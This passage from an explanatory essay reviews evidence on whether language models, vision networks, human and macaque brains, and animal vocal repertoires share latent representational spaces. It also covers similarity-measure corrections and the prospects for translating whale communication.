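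The method did less well on unfamiliar material. For medical records, accuracy in the same 14 directions ranged from 1% to 60%. Between the text models and CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts. For one pair of models, removing any of the main components they tested reduced accuracy to zero.

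The result is strong evidence that these text models share structure, because the translator had no paired examples to memorise. It is weaker evidence that they share a geometry in the strict sense, because the adapters can bend a space as well as rotate it. The result is also limited to models trained on text, and the passages for each pair of models came from the same collection.

Matching pictures to text is harder. *It's a (Blind) Match!* matched pictures of ten categories to the categories' names using only the distances between categories. It averaged the embeddings of many pictures for each category and of several phrases for its name. With DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, the matching was 80% correct on one set of photographs and 100% on another set of the same ten categories. Accuracy fell as the number of categories grew, even though the researchers had used the known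 pairs to select categories on which the models agreed. Untrained networks also showed some agreement between pictures and text, so not all of this agreement comes from learning.

Networks trained on paired observations of the same scene may be a better place to look for a shared space than language models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves that certain networks trained on such pairs learn the same representation, up to a rotation. These networks, called joint-embedding predictive architectures, learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of another. Next-word prediction is a poor version of this training, because the two parts of a document that it pairs may describe different things. Training on two descriptions of the same scene achieved the same agreement with vision models from 42 times fewer samples. A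 text network with 109 million parameters, trained this way, agreed with the vision model DINOv2 better than any language model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters.

This matters for comparisons with people, who often hear words while looking at what the words describe. If a shared space exists, a language model's latent space may approximate it poorly.

### Neighbours, relations and distances

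The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. A team at EPFL began by asking why two untrained, random networks would get a similarity score above zero (EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes, both of which make larger models look more alike than they are.

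The first is width, the number of dimensions. With many dimensions and few pictures, some directions in one space will line up with directions in the other by chance. For measures that compare all the distances or similarities at once, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of pictures. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. The neighbour measure hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and pictures.

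The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to match well by chance alone. Deeper models have the same advantage in brain comparisons that report only the best layer.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They break the link between pictures and captions by putting the captions in random order, using the same order for every layer, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they take as a threshold the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

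(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If the observed score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall geometry, rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Video models gave a similar result. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, which holds that models converge on which things are close to each other but not on how far apart things are.

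For example, two models might both place dogs next to wolves and cars next to trucks, while one puts the animals close to the vehicles and the other far away. The models would share neighbours but not overall geometry. Gröger and colleagues call their proposal a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two spaces with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

The contrast between local and global may not be quite right either. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge on which items are related, but much less on the distances between them. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the global measures also compare distances. When the paper tested these two differences separately, agreement about which items are related grew with the models' ability even across the whole space. The trend weakened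 at both the local and the global scale as the test required closer agreement on distances.

Language models may agree with each other more closely than with vision models. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, describes new work from Stanford in which a simple rotation and scaling relates the neurons of one language model to those of another. A rotation preserves distances, so this suggests that the models' spaces share more than which items are neighbours. But language models learn from much the same text, which makes this an easy case for the hypothesis.

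These results limit how far the Platonic hypothesis supports the shared-code claim. If the geometries of capable models don't fully converge, the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a brain to share a particular model's geometry, though the two could still agree on many of the items that lie close together. Similarity between systems also doesn't determine what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen on a dark night, it might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night". Both interpretations would remain possible even if the state occurred in exactly the same situations in two systems.

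### Vision models and the visual cortex

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. A model should match the brain better if it is larger, is trained on more tasks, or learns from several kinds of input, such as images and text. In the podcast recordings, larger language models matched the brain better, but only up to about 7 billion parameters. Vision provides a better test because researchers have spent more than a decade comparing networks with recordings from individual sites in monkeys' brains.

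The results do not show steady convergence. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports that networks account for only about half of the variance in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area that responds to objects, and that this figure has barely changed in ten years. He cites a 2025 study by Drew Linsley and colleagues in which, above about 70% accuracy at classifying test images, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well and agreed less with human judgments. In another 2025 study, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that more training data kept making networks behave more like people, but that the match with neurons levelled off.

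Other kinds of models may still have a higher ceiling. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* that models which process video, sound and text together converge on brain-like representations. Their encoding models ranked first in a public competition to predict brain responses to unfamiliar films. This shows that such models predict brain responses well, but convergence would require their match to the brain to keep improving as the models improve.

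Mineault's second gap concerns predicting the model from the brain. Muzellec and Kar's experiment used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) also mentions 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in the monkeys' neural responses often contained many units that those responses could not predict. Recording too few neurons is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since two monkeys' brains predict each other about equally well.

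The units that brain activity could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour. The other units may respond to details that help a network classify its training images but that a brain ignores. Adversarial training teaches networks to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them, which should make them rely less on fragile details. Mineault notes that brain activity predicts networks better when they have been trained this way, which supports this explanation.

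In a debate with Brunton, covered in The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Mineault treats convergence between brains and sufficiently capable networks as the default. He thinks the differences between them deserve study because they may reveal what is special about brains.

### A small shared core

Other work on vision seems to support the Platonic hypothesis. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) split the layer activity of networks into principal components, which gave more than 200,000 dimensions. The networks differed in their random starting values, architecture or task. Chen and Bonner scored each dimension by how well other networks could predict it (universality) and how well fMRI responses could predict it (brain similarity). The responses came from eight people who all saw the same 872 photographs.

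Most dimensions scored close to zero on both, but a small minority scored high on both. The two scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 in the three groups of trained networks. Part of this correlation arises because the strongest components are usually the most universal. When Chen and Bonner controlled for a component's rank, the correlation fell to 0.29 to 0.40.

They then cut each network down to its ten most universal dimensions, and then to five. Its match with the visual cortex, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), hardly fell and in most cases rose slightly. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions also captured meaning, grouping photographs into people, sports, animals and food. The distances between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with the distances between embeddings of their captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the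 correlation was zero. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these mostly reflected simple features such as gradients of brightness, and they matched the brain less well.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extends this to 162 models and to recordings from monkeys. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both activity in the inferior temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgments (0.76).

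A shared core is compatible with the mismatch that Muzellec and Kar found. Mineault's explanation is that a network can have a few strong dimensions in common with the brain and many weak ones of its own, which barely affect RSA. Suppose, for example, that a network has ten shared dimensions with a variance of 5 each and 1,000 private ones with a variance of 0.05 each. Each group then has a total variance of 50. If every unit mixes all the dimensions in proportion, activity in a brain that has only the shared ones can predict at most half of the variance in the network's activity.

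RSA would hardly detect the private half. The squared distance between two pictures is the sum of their squared differences on every dimension. If the values follow a normal distribution, each group contributes 100 on average. The contribution of the ten shared dimensions has a standard deviation of about 45 across pairs of pictures. The 1,000 private differences largely average out, so the standard deviation of their contribution is only about 4.5. The private dimensions therefore add nearly the same amount to every squared distance and hardly affect which pictures are closer together. The squared distances in the full network would correlate at more than 0.99 with those in the shared core alone.

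The two studies' results also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Chen and Bonner's measure of brain similarity is a reverse prediction, from the brain to the network, and it too was close to zero for most dimensions.

A good RSA score therefore doesn't mean that a brain and a network share most of their dimensions. The success of five or ten dimensions also doesn't mean that the brain uses so few. Mineault cites recordings from the mouse visual cortex in which the variance of successive dimensions falls roughly as 1/*n*, so the hundredth still has about a hundredth of the variance of the first. RSA could miss differences among the many weak dimensions of such a code as easily as it misses the private dimensions in the example.

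Even the shared core may partly reflect the choice of networks. Chen and Bonner studied conventional vision networks, most of which were trained on similar photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on very different sets of images, such as faces or large-scale places, still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most similar to the brain. The study did not test whether networks trained only on text learn the same dimensions, which matters most for the shared-code claim.

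## Testing for the same structure in the brains and choices of other animals

The comparisons between language models and brains described so far all involved people, who have language. The fourth test is whether the same structure appears in other species. Macaques can't follow a spoken story, but researchers can test them with photographs, because a language model can predict how a human brain responds to a photograph from only a sentence describing it.

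### Predicting responses to pictures from their captions

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used brain scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. The participants saw no captions. Five other people had described each photograph in a sentence, and the researchers embedded those sentences with MPNet, a language model tuned to produce one vector per sentence. They averaged the five vectors for each photograph and fitted encoding models that predicted the scans from these averages.

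The embeddings predicted activity across much of the high-level visual cortex, nearly as well as the other participants' average responses did. The team also gave the encoding models a few invented sentences about people and a few about landscapes, none of which described a photograph from the experiment. The predicted activity differed in the areas that earlier research had linked to people and to places.

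People also organise pictures and captions in similar ways. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 of the photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and to do the same with 100 captions. The average distances in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.781. Between individuals the correlation was only 0.161, because each person's arrangement is noisy and partly personal. The caption arrangements predicted the scanned participants' responses to the photographs almost as well as the picture arrangements did, with peak correlations of 0.353 for captions and 0.363 for pictures. Captions therefore preserve much of the information that the high-level visual cortex distinguishes.

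This match could have several explanations. The people in the scanner had to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and Doerig and colleagues cannot rule out that they silently described it to themselves. A lifetime of using language may also have changed how the human visual cortex sorts what it sees. Or the match may not require the viewer to have language, if photographs and text reflect the same patterns in the world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests. Only this last explanation would apply to an animal that cannot speak.

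### Naming the right things

To find out what in a caption produces the match with brain activity, Doerig and colleagues compared full captions with lists of the objects in each photograph, with the caption's nouns or verbs alone, and with an average of its words embedded one at a time. Full captions matched better in every high-level visual area. But scrambling the words of a caption hardly changed its embedding (the correlation with the original was 0.91), and scrambled captions matched the brain about as well as normal ones. The advantage of full captions seems to come from MPNet embedding words such as "surfer", "wave" and "board" together, whatever their order.

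Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing layers. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the same scans with 14 language models trained to predict the next word. The match was already present in the first layer, rose a little and then levelled off. Across models, the strength of the first layer's match had a correlation of 0.97 with the level of the plateau. If the match depended on combining words into phrases, which takes several layers, one would expect the later layers to matter more. They describe what the models and the brain share as closer to a "bag-of-concepts" than to a composed sentence.

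The language models' match was also mostly confined to one region on the side of the brain, near areas that respond to bodies and movement. The similarity between people's responses there depended heavily on one distinction, whether the picture contained a person or an animal. Removing that distinction lowered the agreement between people by 30% in that region, compared with 8% in the early visual cortex and 4% in areas that respond to the layout of scenes. In those last two regions, the models' match was close to zero or negative.

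The choice of language model affects this result. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared next-word predictors with text embedders, which have extra training to capture the meaning of whole passages. The embedders predicted activity in the visual cortex better, including in its place-selective areas, and their middle to late layers predicted it best. So deeper processing can help, but this doesn't show that it helps by working out who did what to whom. Photographs of ordinary scenes are a poor test of this, because knowing what is in the picture, such as a man and a dog, is usually enough to guess who is doing what.

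An earlier conference abstract, *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (2024), also reports that the match depends strongly on the nouns in the captions. A good score in the monkey experiment is therefore mainly evidence about which things a brain distinguishes, and much weaker evidence about how it relates them.

### The same thousand pictures in two species

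*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. The human responses came from the fMRI dataset that Doerig and colleagues used. Five of the macaques had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, and the sixth had them in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins.

The team tested 13 networks trained on images alone, 10 trained on images paired with text, and 16 language models, which received only the captions. They fitted encoding models on 500 photographs and tested them on the other 500. The table gives the average brain scores.

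| Brain area | Image-only networks | Image-and-text networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models therefore predict high-level visual activity in an animal that doesn't understand language. They predict activity much less accurately in the early visual cortex of both species, which responds to details, such as edges, that captions leave out. If the regression succeeded in high-level areas only because it had thousands of predictors to choose from, it should have succeeded in early visual cortex too.

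The two high-level scores for language models, 0.332 and 0.338, are hard to compare directly because voxels and electrodes have different amounts of noise. It is safer to compare models within a species. Language models reached 91% of the image-only networks' score in people but only 77% in macaques.

Language models that matched the human brain better also tended to match the macaque brain better, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (0.53 for image-only networks). In two macaques whose activity the team followed over half a second, the scores for language models and image networks rose and fell almost exactly together. If captions captured a late, conceptual stage of processing, the language models' scores should have peaked later than the image networks' scores.

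### The monkey razor

Conwell and colleagues use these results to make an argument they call the monkey razor. If a language model's ability to predict visual activity were evidence that language had reshaped human vision, the model should fail to predict visual activity in monkeys, which have no language. It succeeds, so more likely captions and visual brains both reflect the structure of the visible world.

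The remaining difference between the species could still be due to language. To check this, the team predicted human activity from three sources: the macaques' activity, the best image-only network and the best language model. They fitted a regression for every combination of the three and, as in the control studies on language, found each source's own share by subtraction. The shares of everything the three explained were:

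| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Macaque activity and both models | 46.6% |
| Macaque activity and the language model | 12.1% |
| Macaque activity and the image network | 8.3% |
| Image network alone | 18.4% |
| Language model alone | 14.6% |
| Macaque activity alone, or the two models without it | About 0% |

Macaque activity thus shared 67% with at least one of the models. The other 33% is found only in people. The language model explains slightly less of that 33% than the image network does, but it should explain more if language were the reason only people have it.

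The team also reversed the calculation, predicting macaque activity from human activity and the two models. The language model's own share was then about zero, because most of its contribution overlapped with that of the human recordings (the two shared 25.4%). This is not good evidence that the language model captures something only people have. Everything it explained that the image network did not comes to 26.7% for human activity and 25.4% for macaque activity, so by that measure captions add about as much in both species.

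The razor is an argument from simplicity: language can't be the cause of the match in macaques, and one explanation for both species is simpler than two. In principle, though, language could produce part of the human match while something else produces a similar one in macaques. Conwell and colleagues found a possible trace of this in the human brain, particularly in an area that responds to bodies and their arrangement in a scene. The language model's own contribution was somewhat larger there, and the team suggest that some of the neural code there may be unique to humans.

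The experiments also differed in ways that could hide or mimic an effect of language:

- People looked at each photograph for three seconds, while macaques saw it for 150 milliseconds. Slow fMRI signals may include feedback from areas that process meaning, which would raise the language models' score in people.
- People were doing a memory task, and macaques only had to keep their eyes on a point.
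- Laboratory macaques have seen little of the world in the photographs, such as kitchens, trains and ski slopes.

Any of these could explain why language models trail image networks by more in macaques, and so could language itself.

A deeper limit is that people wrote the captions. Someone who describes a beach as "a man riding a wave" has already found the important things in the picture and ignored the clouds. The embedding reflects what human vision picked out as well as what the language model learned from text. The macaque result therefore shows that people's descriptions pick out things that a macaque's visual cortex also distinguishes. It is weaker evidence that the language model's own space has the same shape as the macaque's, especially because a linear map can reweight that space freely.

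Machine-written captions only partly remove the human describer, because vision-language models learn to describe pictures from human descriptions. Bavaresco and colleagues had five such models describe the photographs, and these captions predicted human visual activity better than a single human caption did. Averaging five human captions eliminated the difference. The study did not include macaques.

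Conwell and colleagues also did not test a plain list of the objects in each photograph. In experiments by Doerig and colleagues, such lists matched the human brain less well than full captions did. Making the same comparison in macaques would indicate how much of the result requires a language model.

### A result that points the other way

*When Vision Learns to Speak* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports a clearer difference between the species. It too compared human fMRI with recordings from macaques that saw the same pictures. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, predicted human brain activity better than MoCo, which learned from images alone, but MoCo was the better match for macaques. CLIP's advantage in people was smaller for animate objects and disappeared in areas that respond to faces. Human responses also reflected how people use objects as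 tools. The researchers conclude that language and action have retuned human vision over evolution.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that people and macaques represent the main visual features alike. In Conwell's averages, adding text to a network's training made no difference to the score in people but lowered it slightly in macaques, from 0.441 to 0.415, the same direction that Wen and colleagues report. This is only weak evidence, though, because Conwell's estimates for networks trained with and without text overlap widely.

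Besides learning from language, CLIP was trained on far more pictures than networks like MoCo usually are, and its captions direct it toward what people care about. A fairer test would train two otherwise identical networks on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, and compare them in both species. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. If the difference holds up, some of the structure that people share with language models would be missing in macaques, most likely for tools and other inanimate objects.

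### Rules that monkeys learn and rules they don't

Brain recordings can contain distinctions that an animal never uses. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges*, tested what macaques can do with what they see. Three macaques with touchscreens on their cages completed about 315,000 trials. In each trial, the macaque dragged a picture into one of two boxes and got juice if it chose correctly. The boxes stood for two categories, such as animate and inanimate, which the macaque had to work out from the rewards.

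The team then introduced new pictures. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (Wang, 2026) explains that training examples alone never show which rule a learner has picked up. If a flamingo goes in one box and a tuna in the other, the rule could be bird versus fish or flying versus swimming. A penguin would distinguish the two rules because it is a bird that swims and can't fly.

The macaques learned to tell animate from inanimate things with about 90% accuracy within six days. In a larger version of the experiment with up to 3,600 new photographs, each shown once, they scored between 75% and 93% on three rules: animate versus inanimate, natural versus artificial, and mammal versus other animals. They did about equally well on kinds of object that had never appeared in training. They could also classify silhouettes, cartoons, and animals photographed without visible legs, so they were not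 relying on one obvious cue such as a face or fur. They made understandable mistakes on a coiled snake and on a roast chicken, which the experimenters counted as inanimate.

The team also tested two arbitrary rules. For one, they assigned 96 pictures to the boxes at random. For the other, they assigned kinds of object at random, so that all apples might go left and all horses right. The macaques learned both rules more slowly than the real categories, and after learning the second they did poorly on new pictures of the same objects.

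A space of similarities would predict this contrast. If a macaque's visual system already places animals in one region and objects in another, a few examples are enough to find the boundary, and new pictures fall on the correct side of it. Random categories have no such boundary. This resembles Gärdenfors's explanation of why people learn natural concepts from few examples, but macaques have no words for these concepts.

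The macaques could sort large objects from small ones and indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but they scored only 46–64% at sorting things related to fire, such as lighters, from things related to water, such as taps. Guessing gives 50%. They were also at chance at sorting objects from Eastern and Western culture, such as mooncakes and Easter eggs. The human participants, students and staff of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were nearly perfect on both tasks that the macaques found hard.

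Image networks trained without captions failed on much the same tasks, scoring 53–75% on fire and water and 46–60% on culture. CLIP did better than chance on both. When the team compared performance on individual pictures across all the tasks, macaques performed most like networks trained without captions, such as AlexNet, and people performed most like CLIP and a similar network.

Knowledge explains this at least as well as language does. A mooncake's shape doesn't show that it is Eastern, and a laboratory macaque has had no chance to learn that it is. CLIP has had that chance, because its training covered much of what people photograph and write about. Wang asks whether macaques raised with richer experience would learn the cultural rules, and testing this would help separate the two explanations. The contrast between the networks is also less clear than "image-only" suggests, because AlexNet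 learned from pictures that people had sorted into named categories.

It is also unclear whether macaques and people used the same rule, even when both succeeded. The pictures that were hard for one species tended to be hard for the other, but the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.43. A reviewer raised this point, and the team plan to check whether pictures that macaques consistently get wrong also slow people down. They claim only that a primate can make the distinction by looking at pictures, not that the macaques understood what "animate" means.

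### Reading one animal's movements with another's decoder

The studies above compare brains with models. Researchers can also test, without using a model, whether two animals of the same species share a latent space. The two animals' neurons do not correspond one to one, so any similarity must lie in the population code.

In 2023 Mostafa Safaie and colleagues tested this with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets and of mice pulling a joystick. The comparison takes four steps:

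1. Reduce each animal's recordings to a few shared patterns, whose changing strengths trace a path during a movement.
2. Pair up trials in which the two animals made the same movement.
3. Find the weighted sums of one animal's patterns that rise and fall most closely with weighted sums of the other's. This method is called canonical correlation analysis.
4. Train a decoder to predict one animal's movements from its aligned paths, then apply it to the other animal.

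Suppose one monkey's first pattern follows the left–right position of its hand and its second follows the up–down position, while another monkey's two patterns follow the sum and the difference of those positions. The patterns differ between the animals, but the right weighted sums recover the same two positions from both, and the paths match once they are aligned.

The real paths were similar enough for decoders to work across individuals. The similarity also held while monkeys planned a reach but had not yet moved, so similar muscle activity cannot fully explain it. In mice, it extended to the striatum, an evolutionarily older structure beneath the cortex. Artificial networks could produce similar behaviour with different internal paths, so similar behaviour does not guarantee similar dynamics. Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity in animals to the wiring plan that members of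 a species inherit.

Later methods rely less on matched trials. In 2025 Adam Gosztolai and colleagues introduced MARBLE, which breaks the flow of neural activity into small pieces and compares the direction in which the activity moves within each piece. In recordings from monkeys and rats, they found representations that were consistent from one animal to another and could also support decoding across individuals.

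This is some of the best evidence that a latent space can be a property of a species as well as a convenient way to plot one animal's data. But two mice inherit much the same brain, which a language model does not share, so agreement between mice is no reason to expect agreement between a mouse and a model. The comparisons are also within a species and mostly concern movement, where a few quantities such as direction and speed describe most of what the animal does. Alignment by canonical correlation also requires knowing which trials correspond. That is simple when two monkeys reach for the same target, but there is no equally obvious way to pair up moments when two animals have the same thing in mind.

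## Looking for latent spaces in animal calls

An animal's calls are much easier to record than its neural activity, and biologists have built up large archives of them. Researchers can turn these recordings into a latent space without any neural data. Much of the current talk of decoding animal languages starts from such spaces, so it matters what determines a call's position in them.

### From a recording to a point

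Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021), in *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, used a network called a variational autoencoder on the calls of mice and zebra finches. It works as follows:

1. The researchers cut a recording into syllables and turn each one into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment. Each picture has 16,384 pixels.
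2. An encoder network compresses the picture to 32 numbers.
3. A decoder network tries to redraw the picture from those numbers.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the redrawn pictures resemble the originals as closely as possible.

The 32 numbers are the syllable's position in the space, although the network used only five to seven of them. Nobody specified what the network should measure, but the positions accounted for 64–95% of the variance in standard measurements such as duration and maximum frequency. The standard measurements predicted the positions less well, so the network also captured differences that those measurements miss.

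*Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires* (Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner, 2020) applied a method called UMAP to more than three million syllables, notes and other sounds from 29 species. UMAP links each sound's spectrogram to the ones most like it, then places them all on a flat map so that linked sounds stay close together. Distances between separate clusters on the map mean much less than distances between neighbours.

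### What the maps have found

Sainburg and colleagues checked in four species whether calls from the same animal landed near each other in the latent space, although the method had no information about which animal made each call. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when an animal's calls lie close together and far from other animals' calls.

| Calls | Silhouette score by caller |
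|---|---|
| Zebra finch distance calls | 0.615 |
| Macaque coos | 0.378 |
| Marmoset phee calls | −0.062 |
| Fruit bat pups' isolation calls | −0.078 |

All four scores were well above chance. Each bat pup's calls tended to fall in certain parts of the map but formed no clear clusters, and the marmosets' calls overlapped along a continuum. Other maps separated the clicks of two species of beaked whale that are hard to tell apart, and grouped swamp sparrows' notes by the region where the birds lived.

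Learned spaces can also correct older descriptions. Goffinet and colleagues found that the ultrasonic calls of mice form a broad continuum, with no gaps between the types into which biologists commonly sort them. They also found that the syllables zebra finches sing to a female are 27–37% less variable in the learned space than those they sing alone, compared with 0–20% less variable by a standard set of measurements.

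Clusters deserve more suspicion than continua, because a clustering algorithm will find clusters even in continuous data. *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* sorted the calls of three gerbil families into 70 clusters. The researchers chose that number using both a statistical criterion and what biologists already knew about gerbil calls, so the clusters are a convenient way to describe the recordings but weak evidence that gerbils have 70 kinds of call.

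### The researcher's space and the animal's

In all these spaces, a call's position depends only on how it sounds. A map of English based on sound would put "bat" next to "pat" and far from "vampire". A language model places words according to the words that appear around them, which is why its space partly reflects meaning. *Deep audio embeddings for vocalisation clustering* compares sorting calls to transcribing speech without understanding it.

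A space learned by a researcher's model therefore describes sounds, and does not show that the animal has the same space in its head. Some of the structure comes from the method. Syllables of a songbird called Cassin's vireo had a silhouette score of 0.252 when Sainburg and colleagues compared the spectrograms directly, and 0.772 after they applied UMAP. The resulting clusters closely matched labels that people had assigned by hand, but a vireo may not hear the syllables as people do.

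A model can also find real structure in animal calls that means nothing to the animals. Voxel51, a software company, describes a 2026 preprint by Rincón Yepes in which general-purpose audio models captured the evolutionary relationships between species about as well as a model built for animal sounds. Related species have similar bodies and make similar sounds, but there is no reason to think that the animals represent how their species are related.

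To connect a map of calls with an animal's mind, researchers need predictions about what the animal will do. Sainburg and colleagues predict that macaques should be able to tell callers apart by their coos more easily than marmosets can by their phee calls. Shepard's law of generalization leads to another prediction. If an animal has learned to respond to one call, its responses to other calls should weaken with their distance from that call in the animal's own space. A map on which responses weaken in the same way is therefore probably a good approximation of that space.

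The autoencoder allows a stricter test, because its decoder can produce calls that no animal has made. Researchers could play an animal a series of sounds that lie on a straight line between two natural calls in the latent space. If the animal's response changed abruptly halfway along the line, it would be dividing the sounds into categories that the latent space lacks. Swamp sparrows hear notes in categories that differ between populations, so a single latent space is unlikely to match what every sparrow hears.

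Biologists play recorded calls to wild animals and watch what they do. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes such playback experiments with bottlenose dolphins in Florida. Laela Sayigh's team has logged more than 250 signature whistles, which work like names. About half of the whistles free-swimming dolphins make are not signature whistles, and the team found 20 other types that several dolphins share. The team played whistles underwater while drones filmed the dolphins from above.

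A consistent reaction to one type would show that dolphins tell it apart from others and care about the difference, but not what the whistle means. A dolphin that swims away might have heard "shark", "danger" or "leave". Research on dogs that press buttons to play recorded words has the same problem. Federico Rossano found that many dogs look toward the door when they hear "outside", no matter who presses the button, but critics replied that this does not show what the word means to the dog.

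Neural recordings would give more direct evidence. Researchers could play an animal many calls, then use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the responses of a population of its neurons with the map. The match would have to remain after controlling for loudness and pitch, which the auditory system tracks anyway. *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization* used a learned space differently, to compare natural mouse calls with calls triggered by stimulating neurons with light. The space served only as a measuring tool, so this method works whether or not mice have such a space themselves.

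### Translation without a dictionary

Playback experiments are a slow way to learn what calls mean, so some researchers hope to translate them all at once. Morris (2025) connects this hope to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *All AI Models Might Be The Same*. Morris helped develop vec2vec, which translates between text models' embeddings without paired examples.

His essay begins with a guessing game. One player thinks of something, and the others ask whether it is closer to Mussolini or to bread, then compare the winner with something new, and continue until they guess the answer. People can play without agreeing on what "closer" means. Morris suggests this is because their brains have built similar models of the same world. If AI models converge on the same relations too, we might be able to translate whale speech into a human language.

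Morris calls the results "still brittle" and says it is not obvious that the method can map accurately even between languages. I would add that the players of his game are all human. The successful tests of vec2vec were also much easier than a test on whale calls would be, since both models had learned from human text. Even so, the method struggled with unfamiliar material.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier proposal that doesn't require the two spaces to have the same shape. The researchers work with Project CETI, a nonprofit that records sperm whales off Dominica. They define a correct translation as what a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both languages would produce. If English has no words for what a whale is talking about, she might only be able to say "(something about echolocation)".

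Their method is to consider many possible translators and keep the one whose English output is most plausible according to a language model. GPT-3, for instance, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". A wrong translator can produce a plausible sentence by luck, but over many sentences its mistakes will produce implausible ones. For example, if it translates "reef" as "ocean basin", it will eventually place sea turtles at the bottom of the deep ocean.

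Goldwasser and colleagues prove how well this works for two simplified kinds of language. In the first, every sentence links two concepts, as in "sharks eat salmon". One of their examples uses Welsh. If *siarc* is the only noun that occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and "sharks" is the only one that does so in English, the two probably match, and the words that occur with them can be worked out next. The share of wrong translations is at most proportional to

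log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

- *n* is the number of concepts in English and *r* the number in the whales' language.
- *d* is the average number of links per concept.
- α is how far the two languages agree about which concepts are linked, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
- *m* is the number of whale sentences available.

More recordings shrink the second term but not the first. With too few links, several translations fit equally well no matter how many recordings we have. If whales and people agreed half as much about the world, each concept would need four times as many links to compensate. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, but this helps only if whales have one.

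The second kind of language has no grammar at all. What helps here is shared nonsense, a fraction α of texts that neither language would ever contain, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". With 99% probability, the share of wrong translations is at most

(6/α) × (the larger of 1/*m* and 16/*T*) × ln(600*K*)

where *T* is the number of different messages whales can send, before removing the nonsense, and *K* is the number of translators under consideration.

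### What would have to be true of whales

The first requirement is data. Sperm whales communicate in codas, short bursts of clicks in a set rhythm. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (2023) trained a network on 2,209 codas to imitate them. If each of these codas is a message and α is ½, the highest value the theorem allows, the formula guarantees an error below 10% only when there are about 160,000 or fewer translators to choose from. There are 362,880 ways just to match nine words with nine meanings. A real search might do better than this worst-case guarantee, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can always beat it by more than a constant factor.

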